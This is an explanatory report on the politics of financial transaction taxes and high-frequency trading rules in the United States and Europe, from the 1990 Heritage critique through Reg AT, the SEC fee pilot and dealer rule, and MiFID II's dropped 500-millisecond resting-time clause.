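The Heritage Foundation's *The Worst Tax Hike* (1990) set out the conservative case against the plan. The foundation, a Washington research group, predicted that pension funds would pay most of the tax and that trading would move to London and Tokyo. It cited a 1963 tax on foreign borrowing in the United States, which had driven dollar lending to Europe. It also quoted Darman, who told a Senate committee in January 1989 that a stock transfer tax had "no evident justification" and could send trading abroad. According to the foundation, the Dow fell 32 points on the first report that the administration was considering the tax.

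A tax could have pushed trading abroad, depending on its design. The tax the budget office described would have covered Americans' trades on foreign markets, though Kiefer doubted that officials could fully enforce this. The White House and Congress only "preliminarily considered" the tax, in the words of *Adverse Implications of a Securities Transactions Excise Tax* (1991), and left it out of that year's budget agreement.

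The bank bailout of 2008 gave the tax a new purpose. In a speech to the House, *Taxpayers Should Not Bail Out the Barons of Wall Street* (DeFazio 2008), the Oregon Democrat Peter DeFazio proposed a tax of 0.25 percent on trades in stocks and commodities. He said it would raise $150 billion a year and more than pay for the bailout. He introduced the resulting bill in February 2009 with seven cosponsors. It would have taxed trades only as much as needed to recover the bailout's net cost. The blog Traders Accounting (2009) published the bill's text for readers who would have had to pay the tax.

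DeFazio soon attached the tax to other causes. In the fall of 2009 the plan was to spend some of the money on roads and railways, and in December a second bill allotted half to reducing the deficit and half to creating jobs. This bill had 33 cosponsors, all Democrats, and exempted mutual funds and retirement, health and education accounts, according to ProPublica's *Let Wall Street Pay for the Restoration of Main Street Act* (2009). The exemptions addressed the objection that ordinary savers would pay the tax. Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa introduced a companion bill, the *Wall Street Fair Share Act* (2009), with three cosponsors.

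The finance industry objected at once. Streetsblog SF's *The Wall Street Transportation Tax* (2009) quoted the chief lobbyist of the Financial Services Roundtable, a trade group, who called the tax punitive and predicted harm to shareholders. More than 58,000 people had signed an online petition against it, and pension managers reportedly disliked it too. The leaders of DeFazio's own party, which then controlled both houses, did not support the bill either. Streetsblog LA's *DeFazio, Perlmutter Drafting New Version of Wall Street Transport Tax* (2009) reported that Senator Charles Schumer of New York had written that a transaction tax could "harm economic recovery". House Speaker Nancy Pelosi urged caution. Neither bill left committee.

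In 2011 DeFazio cut the rate to 0.03 percent. ProPublica's *Wall Street Trading and Speculators Tax Act* (2011) lists 36 cosponsors, again all Democrats, and no action after the House sent the bill to its tax-writing committee. A 0.03 percent tax would hardly matter to a pension fund, but on a $50 share it comes to 1.5 cents, more than seven times the high-frequency firm's profit in the example. Public Citizen's *Reinstituting Tax on Wall Street Trades Is an Old Solution* notes that DeFazio and Harkin proposed the same rate again in 2013, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Keith Ellison preferred 0.5 percent.

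Supporters later settled on a rate between the two. *A Proposal to Tax Financial Transactions* (2020) recommended 0.1 percent on stocks, bonds and derivatives, which would eventually raise about $60 billion a year. It argued that trading costs in many markets had recently fallen by more than the tax would add, so the tax would reverse only part of that drop. This is a good reply to predictions that markets would stop working, but a weaker one to worries about high-frequency market makers, whose thin margins helped lower those costs.

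The most recent bill, the Wall Street Tax Act of 2025, would set the tax at 0.02 percent and raise it to 0.1 percent by 2030, according to BillTrack50's *Wall Street Tax Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and five other Democrats introduced it in June 2025, along with a House version. The sponsors cited both revenue and high-speed trading. They expected the tax to raise $750 billion over ten years, according to the Office of Rep. Adam Smith's *Smith, Hoyle, Schatz Introduce New Legislation to Reduce Economic Inequality* (2025), and Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the bill "puts a price on the risky, high-speed trading" that benefits Wall Street. A year later, the Senate bill had not moved beyond the Finance Committee, according to the bill tracker WTFVote (*Wall Street Tax Act of 2025*).

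### The French and Italian taxes

Several countries have taxed share trading for a long time. Britain introduced its stamp duty in 1694 and now charges 0.5 percent on transfers of shares in British companies, wherever the buyer lives. The duty is hard to avoid because a buyer who does not pay it has no enforceable title to the shares. It exempts market makers and most derivatives, and in the mid-2010s it raised about £3 billion a year. Sweden taxed trades made through Swedish brokers, so investors could avoid the tax by using foreign brokers. It repealed the tax in 1991 after seven years. Burman and colleagues conclude from such cases that a tax's design matters a great deal, and that the taxes in London, Hong Kong and Singapore show that taxing trades is workable.

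France introduced its own tax in 2012, while the European Union was still arguing about a common one. For revenue, it charged 0.2 percent on purchases of shares in French companies worth more than €1 billion, a rate it has since raised. It also tried to discourage speculation with a levy of 0.01 percent on orders that high-frequency traders change or cancel, and another on some contracts that insure against a government's default. The French tax code contains the kind of definition that American law lacked. It defines high-frequency trading as habitually sending orders for one's own account by an automated mechanism.

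Italy followed in 2013 with a similar pair of taxes and a further one on derivatives based on shares.

| | France, 2012 | Italy, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on buying shares | 0.2 percent | 0.1 percent on an exchange, 0.2 percent elsewhere |
| Levy on high-frequency orders | 0.01 percent of their value | 0.02 percent of their value |
| Orders that count | Those changed or canceled within half a second, once they exceed 80 percent of the day's orders | Those changed or canceled within half a second, once they exceed 60 percent of the day's orders |
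| Main exemptions | Market makers | Market makers and pension funds |

Suppose a firm in France enters orders worth €1 billion in a day and cancels €950 million of them within half a second. The first €800 million of cancellations is untaxed. The firm owes 0.01 percent of the other €150 million, or €15,000. It can avoid the levy by canceling fewer orders or waiting slightly longer to cancel them. The levy therefore works like a minimum resting time, except that traders can pay to cancel sooner.

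Few firms had to make that choice, because market makers were exempt and the French levy covered only firms that operated in France. A firm without a French business could trade French shares from London without owing the levy. Both countries' main taxes on buying shares also missed the fastest traders, because they applied to an investor's net purchases at the end of the day. A high-frequency firm that buys and sells the same number of shares in a day has no net purchases. In late 2016 the French parliament voted to tax trades within the day from 2018, but a new government had the extension repealed before it took effect.

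Burman and colleagues attribute the French exemptions to the government's fear that trading would move to other European countries. France also left out bonds and most derivatives. The resulting tax fell mostly on people who kept their shares overnight, the reverse of what Keynes and Tobin intended. It was still a reasonable choice for a government that mainly wanted revenue. Economists who later measured the effects found little sign that either country's taxes had calmed its market.

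### The European Union's proposal

In September 2011 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a common tax to keep traders from avoiding national taxes by moving to a neighboring country. The buyer and the seller would each have paid 0.1 percent on trades in shares and bonds, and 0.01 percent on derivatives. The tax would have depended partly on where the buyer and seller were based, so a German bank could not have avoided it by trading in New York. Market makers would have paid it too.

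Most EU laws on financial markets need only a large majority, but the EU treaties require every member government to agree to a tax law, so a single government can block a tax. Britain, which had Europe's largest financial center, opposed the transaction tax. Sweden also opposed it, because of its own experience with one. By the summer of 2012 it was clear that the governments would not agree.

EU law allows at least nine countries to go ahead without the others, a procedure called enhanced cooperation. Eleven did so, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, and in February 2013 the Commission proposed a tax for them with the same scope and minimum rates as before. However, the eleven still had to agree unanimously. They met regularly but reached no agreement, according to Baert's briefing for the European Parliament, *Financial transaction tax (FTT)*. Estonia left the group in March 2016.

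The remaining ten countries tried to reach agreement by taxing less. They disagreed especially about derivatives, and a starting date of January 2017 passed without a law. They discussed an exemption for market makers in thinly traded shares, and some governments, including Belgium's, wanted to protect pension funds. These concessions answered real objections, but each made the tax less useful to the governments that wanted to raise revenue or curb speculation.

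In December 2019 Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, circulated a much smaller plan modeled on the French tax. It would have charged 0.2 percent on purchases of shares in companies worth more than €1 billion. It excluded bonds and derivatives and let countries exempt pension savings. These limits were meant to win over reluctant governments. Austria, one of the ten, had wanted the original tax and rejected the new plan because it would tax small shareholders and spare speculators.

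For a while, the EU still considered the tax as a possible source of money for its own budget. In 2020 the Parliament, the governments and the Commission agreed on a timetable for new revenues that included a transaction tax, subject to a study of its effects. In June 2023 the Commission conceded that the prospects of agreement were "limited". On October 21, 2025, it listed the 2013 proposal among 25 that it intended to withdraw within six months. In the annexes to its 2026 work programme, it gave the same general reasons for withdrawing all 25, including their age, lack of progress and "potential burden".

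Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, welcomed the programme's financial measures as pragmatic. Members of the European Parliament told the taxation commissioner of their "frustration and incomprehension", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express frustration at European Commission's withdrawal of five proposals*. Damiani's *Matthias Ecke MEP believes that financial transaction taxes should be harmonised* reports that Ecke, a German Social Democrat who was drafting the Parliament's position on taxing finance, warned of missed revenue and declining public confidence.

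On July 7, the European Parliament passed a milder final resolution, *A coherent tax framework for the EU's financial sector* (2026). Members recalled their consistent support for an EU-wide tax and the 2020 agreement, acknowledged the lack of progress, and took note of the withdrawal, but did not ask for a new proposal. They observed that at least seven member countries had transaction taxes, with no coordination of rates or scope, and complained that the variety of national taxes on finance made Europe less competitive. The only purpose the resolution gave for the transaction taxes and bank levies discussed after 2008 was to offset the costs of the crisis.

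## American rules on high-frequency trading after 2010

After the Flash Crash, the SEC required brokers to check orders for errors, approved price bands for individual stocks and ordered a central record of trades. Neither the SEC nor the CFTC proposed to ban high-frequency trading or set a minimum resting time for orders. Most of the American measures that failed after 2010 were milder than that. They would have made fast trading firms register, let officials inspect their programs, or changed the fees that reward their trading. Some were safeguards, which does not fit the pattern after 1987, when safeguards usually survived.

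Demand for stronger measures grew in 2014, when Michael Lewis criticized high-frequency traders and their regulators in the best-selling book *Flash Boys*. The SEC Historical Society's *Fine Tuning* describes strong public pressure on the SEC to abolish such trading. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, refused. In a conference speech that June, *Enhancing Our Equity Market Structure* (White 2014), she said the market was "not fundamentally broken, let alone rigged". Large institutional orders cost over 10 percent less to execute in 2013 than in 2006, and spreads were as narrow as they had ever been. These figures made it harder to argue that investors had been better off before, though they do not prove that fast traders caused the savings. White was wary of using rules to set the right trading speed. She preferred to let exchanges experiment with slower trading and to bring more of the fast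 firms under supervision.

### Flash orders

The SEC's first attempt to curb fast traders came eight months before the Flash Crash and was unrelated to it. An exchange must generally send an order elsewhere if another exchange has a better price. Suppose an investor wants to buy a share, and the cheapest offer is $50.02 on the investor's exchange but $50.01 on a rival exchange. Before sending such an order to the rival, some exchanges "flashed" it to their own members for a fraction of a second. If a member agreed to sell at $50.01, the exchange kept the trade and the fee. Only firms with very fast computers could respond in time. Critics objected that these firms learned about orders before the public did, and that the trader who had publicly offered the best price lost the sale.

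Senator Schumer, who warned against a transaction tax the same year, pressed the SEC to ban flash orders. In September 2009 the SEC proposed a ban, which would have removed an exception from its rules on publishing quotes. Nasdaq and a rival, BATS, had already stopped flashing stock orders, although another competitor, Direct Edge, continued. No court or vote defeated the ban, but the SEC never adopted it, and it would have had less effect after Nasdaq and BATS stopped.

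### Regulation Automated Trading

The CFTC's Regulation Automated Trading, or Reg AT, was the broadest American attempt to supervise trading by computer. It began in September 2013 with a concept release, a document in which an agency asks for public comment before drafting a rule. The CFTC wanted to know which controls might prevent another Flash Crash or a failure like Knight Capital's.

In December 2015 the CFTC published a proposal, approved unanimously by its commissioners, that would have required every order to pass automatic checks at three points: the trading firm, the broker that held its futures account, and the exchange. Firms that traded by algorithm through a direct connection to an exchange, even those that traded only their own money, would also have had to register with the CFTC and join the National Futures Association, the industry's own regulator.

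The proposal also covered source code, the instructions that programmers write. *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, explains that firms would have had to store the code of their trading algorithms and let CFTC staff inspect it without a subpoena, a formal demand that the recipient can contest in court. A programming error caused Knight's losses, so investigators might well want to read the code after an accident. But the code also contains a firm's trading strategies, which rivals could copy or exploit if the code leaked.

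The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) summarizes the public comments on the proposal. The first round brought 54 letters from exchanges, trade associations, public-interest groups and others. Commenters opposed the three layers of checks, the registration of trading firms, the access to source code, and detailed rules that treated every firm alike. CFTC staff held a public discussion in June 2016 and reopened the comment period, which brought 19 more letters, all expressing concern. Two groups that favor stricter financial regulation, Americans for Financial Reform and Better Markets, also criticized the proposal, but because they thought it relied too much on general principles.

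In November 2016 the CFTC published a revised proposal with two layers of checks, one run by the trading firm or its broker and the other by the exchange. The revision limited registration to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. Staff would have needed the commissioners' approval to demand source code, but they still would not have needed a subpoena. The CFTC received another 27 letters. Their writers thought the rules were still too prescriptive, that the checks might duplicate one another, and that the benefits did not justify the costs.

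Christopher Giancarlo, the CFTC's only Republican commissioner, had voted against the revision, and he became acting chair in January 2017. The commission then took no action on Reg AT until June 25, 2020, when three Republican commissioners outvoted two Democrats to withdraw it. The Republicans also stated that the CFTC would not pursue new registration requirements, access to source code without a subpoena, or detailed lists of controls.

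Heath Tarbert, then chairman of the CFTC, argued that Reg AT wrongly treated automated trading as riskier than other electronic trading, since a person who types an extra zero into an order can also disrupt a market. He thought a list of controls drawn up in 2015 would soon be out of date, and noted that futures trading had since grown by more than 50 percent. In his view, exchanges understood their own systems better than the CFTC did and had strong reasons to keep them running. Electronic markets had also kept working through the Covid-19 lockdowns, when the New York Stock Exchange had to close its trading floor. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz, called the source code provision a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

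The worry that lists will become outdated is a reason to write broader rules or to update them often, but it has little bearing on whether trading firms should register. Dan Berkovitz, one of the two dissenters, made a similar distinction. He conceded that parts of Reg AT "may have been a bridge too far" but thought its work on identifying and controlling risks was worth keeping.

### The CFTC's replacement

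At the same meeting the CFTC proposed a much shorter set of Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which applied directly only to exchanges. An exchange would need rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It would also have to run automatic checks on all electronic orders and tell the CFTC promptly about any significant disruption. It could use any reasonable methods to do this. The Futures Industry Association, a futures trade group, reported in *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) that the plan drew on "extensive discussions" with its members and other traders.

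Rostin Behnam, the other dissenter on Reg AT, also voted against the replacement and asked what it would change. The CFTC wrote in its explanation of the proposal that exchanges were already addressing "most, if not all" of the risks. Quintenz, who supported the principles, agreed that they only put existing practice into the rulebook. The commissioners therefore disagreed more about whether existing practice was good enough than about what the rule would do.

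Behnam cited a surge of messages in the fall of 2019 in the market for Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on dollar interest rates. The volume of data reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange increased its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders. Behnam thought the limits in Reg AT could have prevented the surge. Tarbert's side could answer that the exchange had solved the problem itself, though only after the surge. Behnam also thought the principles were so vague that exchanges could not know what the CFTC might later punish them for.

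The CFTC adopted the principles in December 2020 by four votes to one. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020), Behnam complained that only one word had changed since the proposal. He also cited the events of April 20, 2020, when the price of an oil futures contract fell by more than $39 in twenty minutes and ended the day at minus $37.63 a barrel. The fall triggered controls of the kind that Reg AT would have required, but the CFTC withdrew Reg AT two months later, before its staff had any real chance to study how those controls had performed.

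Berkovitz voted for the final rule, reasoning that "something is better than nothing", according to FIA's *CFTC finalizes electronic trading principles and bankruptcy reforms* (2020). The rule took effect on January 11, 2021, and exchanges had until July 12 to comply, according to FindKnowDo's *Effective and Compliance Dates Set for CFTC Rule Amendments*. A change of party had helped to end the Reg AT proposal. The party changed back later in January 2021, when Behnam took over as head of the CFTC, but he led it for four years without proposing a new version.

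### The anti-disruptive trading rule

The SEC came closest to restricting how fast firms trade with a rule that White announced in the June 2014 speech. It would have limited aggressive trading by firms using their own money during short periods when the market was fragile. Existing price bands stopped a stock from moving too far, but White thought moves within the bands could also do harm. A broad shock might set off pauses in hundreds or thousands of stocks at once.

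Two years later the SEC still had no proposal. White (2016), in *Equity Market Structure in 2016 and for the Future*, described a study by several agencies of October 2014, when the price of US government bonds suddenly jumped. Banks and fast trading firms accounted for almost all of the excess of aggressive buying. The trades seemed to increase these firms' exposure to the price move, which market makers normally avoid. SEC staff had found signs that some high-frequency firms traded similarly in stocks.

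It was hard to write a rule that stopped this behavior without stopping useful trades. A firm that buys quickly as prices rise may be making a swing worse, or it may be the first to act on real news. The public data feeds the SEC relied on also did not show which orders came from high-frequency traders. White asked the staff to publish their research for comment before the commissioners settled on a proposal.

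White said shortly before leaving office in January 2017 that the staff were still "formulating a recommendation", according to an American Bankruptcy Institute summary of a Bloomberg report. The rule ran out of time, and the SEC does not appear ever to have proposed it, so the industry had no text to attack. Markets Media's *What's SEC's Next Move* reported that an adviser to a high-frequency trading lobby had taken the 2014 speech to mean that "everything is open and on the table".

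### The transaction fee pilot

White had insisted on data before major changes, and the SEC's largest experiment to collect it concerned the fees that exchanges charge. On most American exchanges, a trader whose order waits in the order book receives a rebate when somebody trades against it, and the trader who accepts the order's price pays a fee. If the fee is 0.30 cents a share, the legal maximum since 2005, and the rebate is 0.28 cents, then on 1,000 shares one trader pays $3, the other receives $2.80, and the exchange keeps 20 cents.

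Many high-frequency firms are market makers whose orders earn these rebates. Supporters say rebates encourage firms to quote better prices, which narrows the spread. Critics point out that brokers usually keep the rebates and pay the fees themselves, so they may send a customer's order wherever they profit most. A quoted spread that leaves out the fee also understates the cost of trading.

In December 2018 the SEC adopted a pilot program to find out who was right. It planned to choose 1,460 stocks at random and split them into two equal groups. Exchanges could charge no more than 0.10 cents a share in the first group and could pay no rebates in the second. All other stocks would serve for comparison. The restrictions would last a year, or two if the SEC extended them, with six months of measurements before and after. The lower fee could fund a rebate of at most 0.10 cents a share unless the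 exchange paid part of it from other income. A market maker that earned 0.2 cents a share, like the firm in the earlier tax example, would lose most of its profit unless it quoted wider spreads.

The SEC had received 150 comment letters on an earlier version of the pilot, which had three groups of 1,000 stocks. Many came from listed companies that did not want their own shares included. McCrank (2020) reported in *Appeals court sides with exchanges in U.S. SEC fee row* that large investors were among the critics of rebates. The mutual fund industry's association supported the SEC in court, as did Better Markets and the Investors Exchange, a competitor of the exchanges that sued. Those exchanges were Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and Cboe, according to Thomson Reuters' *Appeals Court Tosses SEC's Maker-Taker Pilot*. They complained that business might move to their competitors because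 the pilot would exclude off-exchange trading, which made up over a third of the total.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the pilot on June 16, 2020, nine days before the CFTC withdrew Reg AT. In *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the judges found that the SEC had taken no position on whether rebates were harmful and had no plan to regulate them. The agency wanted to "shock" the market and see what happened. The court held that the SEC could make rules to address problems, but could not impose large costs on firms merely to learn whether a problem existed.

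The SEC had said that it could not predict the effects without the experiment, and the court counted that uncertainty against the agency. The ruling left some room for a better-justified trial. According to Sherry (2020), one judge who agreed with the result wrote separately that the SEC could run experiments without specific permission from Congress, but needed to say more about the problem and how the rule would help. In September 2024 the SEC lowered the maximum fee for most stocks to 0.10 cents through an ordinary rule, without an experiment, though it later postponed the compliance date.

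### Membership of FINRA

White's other approach, registration, had one clear success. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that inspects brokers and dealers under the SEC's supervision. Dealers that trade away from the exchanges they belong to must normally join it. An old exemption covered exchange members that had no customers and did only limited business elsewhere, such as traders on an exchange floor. But most trades that a firm made for itself through another dealer did not count toward that limit, so a high-frequency firm could trade huge amounts off the exchanges without joining FINRA.

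White announced in 2014 that the SEC would end this exemption. The SEC proposed to narrow it in 2015, and in September 2016 White expected a final rule "in the near future". The SEC proposed a new version in 2022 and adopted it in August 2023, almost seven years later than White had expected. A dealer that trades anywhere other than an exchange it belongs to must now join FINRA, with narrow exceptions, for instance when an exchange sends one of the dealer's orders elsewhere to get a better price.

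The rule lets FINRA inspect firms' records and discipline the firms, but it does not limit how fast or how much they trade. It had a firm legal basis because Congress had already required such dealers to join an association like FINRA and had let the SEC decide on exemptions. The SEC was withdrawing an exemption it had granted. In 2016 the SEC had also approved a FINRA rule requiring people at member firms who design or modify trading algorithms to qualify and register as individuals. That rule placed the responsibility on those people and did not require their firms to hand over code.

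### The dealer rule

A firm that was not registered as a dealer could still avoid FINRA. The law that created the SEC in 1934 requires dealers to register, but exempts people who buy and sell for themselves and not "as a part of a regular business". Most of the largest fast trading firms in the stock market had registered anyway. But White said in 2016 that ten trading firms accounted for about half of the volume in ten-year Treasury notes on electronic platforms, and that most of that volume came from firms that had not registered as dealers.

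In February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule to close this gap, on a three-to-two vote. The rule treated a firm as a dealer if it regularly quoted prices at or near the best available on both sides of the market, or earned most of its revenue from spreads and rebates. Firms with less than $50 million in assets were exempt. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Expands Dealer Registration Requirements*, the SEC estimated that up to 43 firms might have to register, including up to 16 private funds. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, called the rule "common sense" in the SEC's announcement (2024), arguing that firms that acted like market makers should follow the same rules as other market makers.

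Hedge funds and cryptocurrency firms led the opposition. Three associations of fund managers sued in Texas, and two cryptocurrency groups brought a parallel case. The funds predicted higher costs and less liquidity, and warned in their complaint that the rule would drive "many participants from the market altogether", according to The TRADE's *New SEC administration withdraws dealer rule appeal*. Wink, Culhaci and Behar (2025) pointed out in *SEC Withdraws Appeal of Court Decision to Vacate Its Dealer Rules* that cryptocurrency projects that ran on software with no central management might have been unable to meet the duty to check customers' identities. The SEC had created more opponents by defining dealers broadly enough to reach well beyond high-frequency trading.

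On November 21, 2024, a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas struck down the rule in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. Securities and Exchange Commission*. The judge concluded that when Congress passed the law in 1934, "dealer" meant someone who bought from and sold to customers. A firm that traded only for itself had no customers, however much liquidity its trades provided. The judge also noted that the agency had needed to write an exception for the Federal Reserve, which suggested that the SEC's definition was too broad.

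The SEC replied that the law mentions customers when it defines brokers but not when it defines dealers. It also cited a 1934 legal treatise for the view that a trader without customers might count as a dealer if the business was large enough. The judge answered that the SEC had not read the law that way until recently. The decision was based on the meaning of the law, so better evidence about the risks of high-frequency trading could not have changed the outcome.

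A higher court might have disagreed with the decision to strike down the rule, and the SEC told the judge that other courts had already rejected the funds' reading of history. The SEC appealed on January 17, 2025, three days before President Biden left office. On February 20, under acting chair Mark Uyeda, who had voted against the rule, it dropped the appeal without explanation, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Mondaq's *Revisiting the SEC's Attempted Expansion of the Dealer Definition* (2025) confirmed that August that the old distinction between dealers and traders still applied.

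### The proposals withdrawn in 2025

On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew 14 unfinished proposals, most of them from Gensler's time as chair. Several concerned the business of fast trading firms. *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules* (Hemmerich and Pinedo, 2025) describes what each would have done.

The most ambitious proposal was the Order Competition Rule. When an ordinary investor places an order through an app, the broker usually sends it to a large trading firm called a wholesaler, which fills the order from its own inventory and often pays the broker for sending it. The rule would have required wholesalers to first offer many of these orders in an open auction, where other traders could give the investor a better price. Wholesalers such as Citadel Securities and Virtu, which are also among the largest high-frequency market makers, opposed it. A companion proposal would have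 required brokers to follow more detailed procedures for getting customers a good price, especially when the broker had a conflict of interest.

Another proposal would have barred exchanges from giving volume discounts, which favor the largest firms, on orders that brokers handle for customers. Exchanges could have kept the discounts for firms trading on their own account, but would have had to disclose information about them. Critics of Gensler's program argued that the SEC had issued too many proposals too quickly, without studying how they would work together. The objection was reasonable because wholesalers, brokers and exchanges would all have had to adjust at once.

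The SEC also withdrew several proposed safeguards. One would have extended its rules on reliable computer systems, which already covered exchanges and clearinghouses, to more firms. Others dealt with cybersecurity. CIO's *SEC Withdraws 14 Biden-Era Rulemaking Proposals* observed that the SEC did not give a specific reason for each withdrawal. The SEC's notice in *Regulation Best Execution* (2025) states only that the agency does not intend to finish these rules and would have to issue a new proposal to revive them. In November 2026 the SEC still listed them as withdrawn.

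## European rules on high-frequency trading after 2010

Unlike the United States, the European Union passed a law with rules specifically for high-frequency trading. The law, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), covers exchanges, brokers and trading firms in every member country. The first directive, which applied from 2007, had no rules on high-frequency trading. During negotiations over MiFID II, the European Parliament voted to require orders to stay open for at least 500 milliseconds, but the final law left this out.

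The Parliament had to agree on a text with the Council, where national ministers meet. Unlike the transaction tax, MiFID II did not need every government's consent, so Britain could not block it alone.

### The 500-millisecond clause

The European Commission's proposal of October 2011 included rules for algorithmic trading, the EU's term for most automated trading, but none specifically for HFT. Karremans and Schoeller, in *MiFID II between European rule-making and national market surveillance*, credit the Parliament with making HFT a separate subject of the law. Markus Ferber, the center-right German member responsible for guiding the bill through the Parliament, proposed in the summer of 2012 that orders stay open for at least half a second and that traders pay penalties for canceling too many.

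The Parliament's economic committee postponed its vote in July because members could not agree on HFT and other matters. On September 26 it approved the bill by 45 votes to none, after dealing with more than 2,000 amendments, according to Markets Media's *What's In And What's Out In MiFID II*. The full Parliament adopted its amendments a month later. The clause in the European Parliament's *Markets in financial instruments, and repeal of Directive 2004/39/EC* (2012) required exchanges to keep all orders "valid for a minimum of 500 milliseconds" and to prevent anyone from canceling or changing them sooner. Because it covered everybody's orders, exchanges would not have needed to identify high-frequency traders, and people placing orders by hand would never have noticed it.

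Supporters thought that many fast orders were not genuine offers to trade. In Markets Media's *HFT Beginning to Succeed in Mission to Sway Europe's Politicians*, Steve Grob of the trading technology company Fidessa summarized the regulators' complaint that the constant replacement of quotes clogged data systems with noise and distorted the picture of a share's real price. Finance Watch, a lobby group for consumer organizations, trade unions and others, argued that HFT drained useful liquidity and damaged investors' trust. The Parliament warned in its text that fast traders' "information advantage" might lead other investors to trade where they could avoid fast traders. The consultant David FitzGerald expected the rule to reduce liquidity but did not mind, because he thought many HFT orders existed only to test or shift the market.

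The main objection was that the rule would force market makers to honour stale quotes. Suppose a market maker offers a share at €50.01, and a tenth of a second later news makes it worth €50.05. Normally the market maker would cancel the offer. Under the rule, the offer would stay open for another 400 milliseconds, and a fast trader could buy at €50.01 and gain 4 cents at the market maker's expense. Market makers would have had to widen their spreads to cover such losses. The rule would have restrained traders who post offers but not traders who accept them, so it could have increased the advantage of speed, which its supporters disliked.

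The industry also defended frequent cancellations. In *Positions on key MiFID 2 provisions* (2013), FIA EPTA, a trade association for firms that trade with their own money, gave the example of a share whose price moves within a 15-cent range during the day. A market maker quoting a 10-cent spread has to update its quote only a few times, while one quoting a 1-cent spread has to do so more than a thousand times. This explains why an honest market maker cancels so many orders, although it does not show that every firm cancels for that reason.

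Grob suggested a compromise in which firms could withdraw a quote at any time but would have to wait before posting a new one. That would have reduced the noise without forcing anyone to keep a stale quote open.

### The industry's campaign and the Foresight study

FIA EPTA's members included Optiver, Citadel Securities and Knight Capital. Its secretary-general, Mark Spanbroek, admitted that these firms had neglected politicians because they dealt only with other professionals and had never needed to explain themselves. He recalled a 30-second holding period in Amsterdam in the 1990s, when prices froze and professionals "made a killing" at the public's expense (Flanagan 2012, *HFT Chief States His Case as EU Politicians Continue to Meddle*). That period was 60 times as long as the one Ferber wanted, so the story is better evidence that stale quotes are dangerous than of how much harm Ferber's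 rule was likely to cause.

According to the same article, a committee of Britain's House of Lords had examined the Commission's original proposals. The committee saw a strong case for circuit breakers but thought some other measures might do harm, and that nobody could yet be certain of HFT's effects.

The British government had commissioned its own research through Foresight, a program in its science office. The study, *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*, came out in October 2012, the same week as the Parliament's vote. It found that computer trading had generally made markets more liquid and trading cheaper, but could set off self-reinforcing price swings in some conditions. It supported circuit breakers. The academics who advised it doubted that resting times would help, largely because these would favor traders who accept quotes over those who post them.

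The study gave opponents of the clause support from outside the industry. FIA EPTA quoted its findings on liquidity and costs in the 2013 paper, but not its warning about price swings. The British government, which paid for the research, was not neutral, since it reportedly opposed the Parliament's version of MiFID II, but the argument about stale quotes does not depend on the source of the funding.

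### How the clause disappeared

Many of those involved did not expect the clause to survive. Markets Media's *EU Lawmakers Missing The Point Over HFT Curbs in MiFID II* cited unnamed sources who said that the Parliament had inserted it as a bargaining chip. Stephen McGoldrick of Deutsche Bank was fairly confident that it would not become law, and worried mainly about what the Parliament might demand in exchange for dropping it. WatersTechnology's *MEP Says No to Minimum Resting Times* reported that Kay Swinburne, a British member of the committee that had approved the clause, called it "unlikely" to remain.

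National governments were divided. France and Italy tended to favor strict rules, while the Netherlands, home to some of the largest HFT firms, wanted light ones. Germany might have been an ally for Ferber, since in the summer of 2012 its finance ministry reportedly wanted a holding period of up to half a second. But on the day of the committee's vote, the German cabinet approved a national bill without a holding period.

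The Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on January 14, 2014, that left out the clause. Euromoney reported that lawmakers had "heeded the calls of some market participants". That fits the evidence of a campaign, but the negotiations were private, and the report does not show whether the lawmakers yielded to pressure, found the argument about stale quotes convincing, or gave up the clause in exchange for something they wanted more. In April the Parliament approved the final text by 574 votes to 23, with 34 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Markets in financial instruments. Recast* (2014).

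### The German act and the final law

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act took effect on May 15, 2013, while the EU was still negotiating. HFT then made up about half of trades on the country's main exchange, according to Markets Media's *Germany's Less Severe HFT Law Looks To 'Front-Run' MiFID II*. The bill required HFT firms to have a license. According to Deutsche Börse, which runs the exchange, the act also requires traders to label algorithmic orders, explain their strategies to supervisors on request, and keep their orders in reasonable proportion to their trades. Spanbroek welcomed the German approach and urged the rest of Europe to learn from it.

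MiFID II ended up much closer to the German act than to the Parliament's text.

| | Parliament's text, 2012 | German act, 2013 | MiFID II, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum resting time | 500 milliseconds | None | None |
| Limit on orders per trade | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange fees | Must be higher for canceled orders and for HFT | Must be higher for excessive use of the exchange's systems | May be higher for canceled orders and for HFT |
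| Identification of orders | HFT orders | Algorithmic orders | Algorithmic orders |

The Parliament's doubts about HFT also disappeared from the law's introduction. In its 2012 version, the Parliament credited trading technology with "arguably increased liquidity" and questioned how deep that liquidity was. The final version listed "increased liquidity" among the technology's benefits without qualification.

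MiFID II has applied since January 3, 2018, a year later than planned because regulators' and exchanges' computer systems were not ready. Any firm that uses HFT needs authorization as an investment firm, even if it trades only its own money. All firms that trade by algorithm must notify the national regulators and test their programs. They must also describe their strategies and controls on request, whereas the CFTC had sought the source code in Reg AT.

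Exchanges must cap the number of unexecuted orders a firm may send for each trade it makes. Italy's exchange already had a similar cap, which FIA EPTA blamed for wider spreads. Exchanges must also provide facilities for testing algorithms, be able to halt trading after sharp price moves, and set the smallest step by which a price can change (the tick size).

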